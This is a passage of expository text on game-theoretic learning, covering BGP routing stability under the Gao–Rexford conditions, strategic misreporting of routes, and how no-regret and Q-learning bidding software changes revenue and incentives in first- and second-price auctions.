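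To prove that no agent gains by abandoning best replies, suppose one agent plays in any other way while the rest continue. In that agent's order of deletions, the deletions before its own turn do not depend on what it does, so the others still make them. Play therefore still ends up among the outcomes that remain at its turn. The best of these for the agent is the equilibrium, which it would also have reached by playing best replies.

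Designers can sometimes create a clear outcome. Ferraioli and Penna report that some variants of TCP have this incentive property if routers use a suitable queueing policy. Suppose programs A and B share a link with a capacity of 6, B and C share another with a capacity of 10, and each program wants as much throughput as possible. If the routers offer every program an equal share of each link and give any unused capacity to the other program, A and B can each count on 3, so sending less is never best for either. Once both send at least 3, each gets 3, and C can get the remaining 7 on the link it shares with B. No program can gain by misleading the others, just as no user can gain by leading under Fair Share.

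The theorem counts only the payoff at the final outcome. An agent may still gain by exploiting the others while they adjust, which matters in a system where conditions keep changing.

Mistakes can also remove the incentive to follow the rule. Suppose the row player in the example chooses the worse action 10% of the time when doing so lowers its payoff by 1, and much less often when the loss is larger. The column player earns about 1.1 per round on average if it follows the same rule, but 2 if it always plays Right. Against Right, the row player loses only 1 by choosing Bottom, so it does so 10% of the time, and each time the column player gets 20. Ferraioli and Penna prove that following the rule remains worthwhile if mistakes are rare enough and each agent's equilibrium payoff is sufficiently higher than the alternatives.

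### Three networks that never settle

Routing between the networks that make up the Internet is the most important example of self-interested agents repeatedly playing best replies. Providers, companies and universities run these networks independently and use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to establish routes. For each destination, a network chooses the route it prefers among those its neighbours announce, then announces its choice to them. Levin, Schapira and Zohar (2008), in *Interdomain Routing and Games*, model this as best-reply dynamics in a game where each network's payoff depends on its own route.

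Best replies do not always settle in this game. Suppose networks A, B and C all have links to one another and to a destination. A's favourite route goes through B and then straight to the destination. B has the same preference for going through C, and C for going through A. Each prefers its own direct link to any other route. If all three start with their direct links, the following can happen:

| Move | A | B | C |
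|---|---|---|---|
| Start | direct | direct | direct |
| 1. A switches | via B | direct | direct |
| 2. B switches | via B | via C | direct |
| 3. A switches back | direct | via C | direct |
| 4. C switches | direct | via C | via A |
| 5. B switches back | direct | direct | via A |
| 6. A switches | via B | direct | via A |
| 7. C switches back | via B | direct | direct |

The last row is the same as the row after move 1, so the cycle repeats forever. No other order of moves would end in a stable routing, because this example has none. In a stable routing, each network would use its direct link exactly when the next one does not, so direct and indirect routes would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks.

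The networks also cannot easily find out whether they are in such a situation. Levin and colleagues prove that determining whether a stable routing exists can require exponentially many bits of communication. If there are two stable routings, some timing of updates makes BGP oscillate forever. Sami, Schapira and Zohar proved this in *Searching for Stability in Interdomain Routing* (2009), before Jaggard, Schapira and Wright proved their more general theorem.

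### A well-behaved game that nobody designed

Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, found conditions that prevent these oscillations. They start from the contracts between neighbouring networks. A customer pays a provider to connect it to the rest of the Internet, while two peers carry traffic between their respective customers free of charge. Levin and colleagues state the conditions as follows:

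1. No network is its own provider, even indirectly through a chain of other networks.
2. Every network prefers routes through its customers to routes through its peers, and prefers those to routes through its providers.
3. A network announces its customer routes to everyone, but announces its peer and provider routes only to its customers.

These conditions rule out the three-network cycle. If the destination is a customer of all three networks, A will prefer a route through B to its direct link only if B is also A's customer. By the same reasoning, C must be B's customer and A must be C's, so each network would indirectly be its own provider, which the conditions forbid. If the destination is instead a peer or provider of all three, B will announce to A its direct route to the destination only if A is B's customer. Likewise, B must be C's customer and C must be A's, which again makes a forbidden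 circle.

The conditions also make business sense. A network earns money from traffic to its customers and pays for traffic through its providers. It has no reason to carry traffic between two networks when neither pays it. BGP does not enforce the guidelines, but Gao and Rexford observe that they match what Internet providers were already doing, which may explain why persistent oscillations had not occurred.

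This case supports Kash and colleagues' expectation that real systems will be well behaved, but not the idea that designers make them that way. Commercial contracts restricted the game, and nobody wrote those contracts to make routing easy to learn. New kinds of contract could remove the restrictions without any change to the protocol.

Under Gao and Rexford's guidelines, each network restricts its own choices and keeps its detailed policies private. Gao and Rexford also considered a central registry that would check all the networks' policies for conflicts, but many providers would refuse to reveal their policies, the check is NP-complete, and policies that passed might still make routes oscillate after a link failed.

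Routing under these conditions is also fast. Sami and colleagues measure time in phases, in which every network updates and hears from all its neighbours. The number of phases is at most about twice the length of the longest chain of customers and providers, although in the worst case n networks need n phases. They cite an estimate of around five for the length of this chain in the Internet, so about ten phases are enough for its tens of thousands of networks.

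Rare mistakes can still prevent convergence if the timing is bad enough. Ferraioli and Penna describe a routing example that satisfies the Gao–Rexford conditions, in which each network in a chain prefers to use the chain only if all the earlier ones do. The order of moves lets an early mistake spread down the chain before anyone corrects it. In the abstract game behind this example, one mistake in about 60 million moves can keep 30 agents out of equilibrium at least 90% of the time. This order is extreme, since the last agent moves only once every 537 million moves. When all agents move regularly, they can tolerate far more mistakes.

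### A false announcement that pays

A network can also misreport its routes, and Levin and colleagues show that it can benefit from doing so even under the Gao–Rexford conditions. Networks X and Y each have a direct link to the destination. Network M has links only to X and Y.

- X prefers to go through Y if Y uses its direct link, and otherwise uses its own.
- Y would prefer to go through M if M had a direct link, and otherwise uses its own.
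- M wants to go through X, and prefers X to use its direct link.

If everyone is honest, Y uses its direct link to the destination, X goes through Y, and M's traffic passes through X and then Y. If M instead keeps telling Y that M has a direct link, Y sends its traffic to M. X then loses the route it wanted through Y and uses its own direct link, which gives M its favourite route, through X and straight to the destination.

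Levin and colleagues propose route verification as a remedy, which lets a network check whether a neighbour actually has the route it announces. Cryptographic signatures can provide this verification. With it, no network can gain by departing from BGP if the routing game has no "dispute wheel", a ring of networks in which each prefers going through the next to using its own route. The three-network cycle contains a dispute wheel, but games that meet the Gao–Rexford conditions do not.

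A network can still misstate its preferences, hide routes or tell different neighbours different things, so the result is not obvious. The proof compares the honest routing with the routing after a successful manipulation. The manipulator's better route was not available under the honest routing, so some network along it must have changed its choice. The changed network closest to the destination on this route could have used its new route under the honest routing, because everything beyond it is the same in both cases. It must therefore prefer its old route. That old route must no longer be available, so another network along it has also changed. Repeating this step eventually leads back to a network already considered, and the resulting ring is a dispute wheel, which contradicts the assumption that there are none. Verification matters when the ring passes through a route that the manipulator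 announced, because the argument needs that route to exist.

Under both conditions, even a group of networks cannot cooperate to help one member without hurting another, and the theorem does not require payments. But it assumes that networks care only about where their own traffic goes. A network that earns money from other networks' traffic also wants to attract it, and Lutu (2010) points out that verification alone is then not enough. The stable routing is Pareto optimal, but the total value of its routes may still be poor. Levin and colleagues show that, even under the Gao–Rexford conditions, guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best total value can take exponential communication.

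### Lying to one's own bidding software

Many online advertisers tell a program what an ad slot is worth to them and let it bid for them in thousands of auctions. The company that runs the auctions often supplies this program, so it controls the learning rule as well as the game. But advertisers can switch to another company's program if it serves them better, and they can also report a false value to the program they have.

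Auction designers have long recommended the second-price auction because bidders have no reason to misstate their values. In *Best-response auctions*, Nisan, Schapira and colleagues (2011) extended this kind of result to learning. They showed that in the related auctions search engines use to sell several ad slots, a bidder does best by repeatedly playing best replies if all the others do so.

No-regret software can behave very differently from truthful bidders. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, studied two bidding programs that use multiplicative weights in repeated second-price auctions. One user values the item at 1 and the other at 0.5. If both programs bid truthfully, the first user's program wins and pays 0.5. In the simulation, it won almost every auction but paid only about 0.27 on average.

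The price is low because the losing program doesn't learn to bid higher. Once the first program always bids above 0.5, the second loses with any bid up to 0.5. All these bids earn zero, so its learning rule doesn't favor 0.5 over 0.1, and it keeps bidding over the whole range.

This gives users a reason to lie. Suppose a user who values the item at 0.4 faces one who values it at 0.5. If both report truthfully, the first user's program almost always loses. If the first user reports 1 instead, the program wins and pays about 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13 per auction. So an auction that is truthful for people who bid directly is not truthful for people who bid through this software.

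In a first-price auction, the losing program has to bid close to its user's value to have any chance, and the winning program learns to bid just above that. The winner therefore pays roughly the second-highest value, as in a second-price auction between truthful bidders, so users do best by reporting their true values to their programs. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for "mean-based" rules, which rarely choose actions that have done poorly on average so far. The proof assumes that play converges, but they suspect this assumption is unnecessary for multiplicative weights.

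The result does not hold for every no-regret rule. Suppose two bidders both value the item at 1, and their programs both bid 0, then 0.46, then 0.64, then 0.73, and repeat. Each wins half the time and earns about 0.271 per auction on average. No fixed bid would earn more against this sequence. For example, a bid just above 0.46 wins two auctions in four and earns at most 0.27 per auction on average. The programs therefore have no regret, although the seller receives less than half of what it would if the bidders competed. If either program departs from the sequence, the other can switch to an ordinary no-regret rule, so both keep their no-regret guarantees.

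Users also have an incentive to misreport their values in first-price auctions for two ad slots. If they report strategically to programs that use multiplicative weights, one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other understates somewhat. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, the seller then gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% when both users are truthful and 33% in the Nash equilibrium.

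### Software that learns to bid low

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found almost the opposite ranking of the two auctions with a different kind of software. Each bidder uses a simple form of Q-learning, keeping one estimate of the value of each possible bid and updating only the estimate for the bid it just made. In each of 1,000 simulations, two bidders who both value the item at 1 and can bid in steps of 0.05 compete in a million auctions.

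The bidders learned to bid competitively in second-price auctions, but their average bid in first-price auctions was only 0.24. Nobody had programmed them to cooperate, and they did not remember past auctions well enough to punish each other for bidding high.

Banchio and Skrzypacz attributed the difference to what happens after an experiment disturbs a pair of low bids. In a first-price auction, the winner learns to win by as little as possible, so its bid stays close to the loser's. When the loser tries other bids, both are likely to end up bidding low again. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid does not affect what it pays, so it has no incentive to lower its bid.

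The seller can remove the problem by telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Suppose both bidders bid 0.3 until one moves to 0.4 and the other follows. A bidder that updates only the estimate for its current bid still has a high estimate for 0.3 and may go back to it. A bidder that is told the lowest winning bid can calculate that 0.3 would now earn nothing, and it updates that estimate too. In the simulations, this information made first-price auctions highly competitive. Google began giving buyers the same information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price.

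| Software | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, values of 1 and 0.5 | Price close to 0.5, as under competition | Price about 0.27 |
| Q-learning, own payoff only, both values 1 | Average bid 0.24 | Competitive |
| Q-learning, with the lowest winning bid | Competitive | Already competitive without it |

A seller therefore has to consider the bidders' software when choosing between these auctions. A first-price auction that reveals the lowest winning bid seems the safer choice, since it did well in both studies and provides information that multiplicative weights needs. But the evidence covers only a few algorithms, and *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) stresses that the low first-price revenue comes from specific implementations with symmetric bidders.

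### How a seller can exploit a learner

A designer with its own interests can also exploit agents that learn. In 2018, Mark Braverman, Jieming Mao, Jon Schneider and Matthew Weinberg showed that a seller can take almost all the value of trade from a buyer that uses a mean-based no-regret rule.

In a simplified example, a buyer values an item at either 1 or 2 each round, with equal probability, and the seller does not know which. At a fixed price, the seller can earn at most 1 per round on average, either by charging 1 and always selling or by charging 2 and selling half the time. Suppose the buyer's rule is to buy unless its past purchases have lost money overall. The seller gives the item away for 1,000 rounds and then charges 12 for 200 rounds.

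| | Value of 1 | Value of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's total after the free rounds | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Loss on each later purchase | 11 | 10 |
| Purchases at a price of 12 | 91 | 200 |
| Total payment | 1,092 | 2,400 |
| Buyer's final total | −1 | 0 |

The seller earns about 1.46 per round on average, close to the item's average value of 1.5. The buyer ends up with nothing but has almost no regret, because neither always buying nor never buying would have earned more than zero. If the buyer had stopped as soon as the price rose, it would have kept 1,000 or 2,000, but regret is measured only against fixed actions, and this is not one.

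Forgetting old payoffs, as stage learners do, does not protect the buyer. A seller who knows when stages begin can repeatedly give the item away in one stage and charge 12 in the next, so the buyer's losses grow without limit. But Braverman and colleagues also constructed a no-regret rule against which the seller can do no better than charge the best fixed price. Agents who suspect a designer's motives therefore have good reason to reject the learning rule the designer recommends.

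### More capable agents

The bidders in these studies were simple algorithms that did not try to predict how others would learn. Banchio and Skrzypacz left out versions that remember recent auctions, partly because their design guides bidders towards tacit collusion. They cite earlier work in which pricing algorithms that track past prices learned strategies typical of cartels. More capable software may therefore be less likely to behave as designers expect simple learners to behave.

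Markets now include such software. Novikov (2026) writes in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* that learning AI systems have both participated in and designed mechanisms since 2023. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) tests language models as bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction.

In *Agentic Markets*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) survey the theory of markets in which learning agents set prices, bid and order stock. Because such markets may converge, cycle or behave chaotically, Bichler and colleagues recommend studying particular markets and learning algorithms instead of looking for a guarantee that covers all games. This is close to the argument from design, but their survey concentrates on agents that follow gradient and no-regret rules, not on agents that depart from a rule to mislead others.

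### How much can one agent gain in a large population?

Kash and colleagues would reply that one agent among thousands has too little influence to gain much by misleading the others. This is mostly right in a large anonymous game. With random matching, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 agents, one agent can change anyone's expected payoff by at most 0.0001 in a round. Stage learners also tolerate a small share of agents that behave arbitrarily.

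A small influence can still matter if the population is close to a tipping point. In the joint-project game, if one agent in 10,000 raises its effort from 0 to 8, the average rises by 0.0008. If this takes the average past the tipping point of 4.75, everyone moves towards the better equilibrium instead of the one with no effort. But the average must already be within 0.0008 of 4.75, and the agents' own experiments would usually have a larger effect.

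The reply is much weaker when payoffs depend on who does what. M's lie worked because it changed the choices of two neighbours, and it would work just as well if thousands of other networks existed elsewhere. Large auction platforms have a similar problem, because even with a million advertisers, only a few may seriously compete for a particular slot. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the seller to lose less when there are many advertisers whose values vary, but they say it is far from clear that the loss is small. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added a third bidder, revenue in the first-price auction rose, but the bidders still settled on low bids.

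Large numbers also offer less protection when many agents use the same software. If one company's program acts for 30% of the agents in the random-matching example, the company can change expected payoffs by up to 0.3 by updating the program. That is 3,000 times the influence of a single agent, and 30% is far more than the roughly 3.3% of arbitrary agents that stage learners can tolerate in that example. A designer who relies on large numbers therefore needs to know both how many agents there are and how many of them any one company or program controls.
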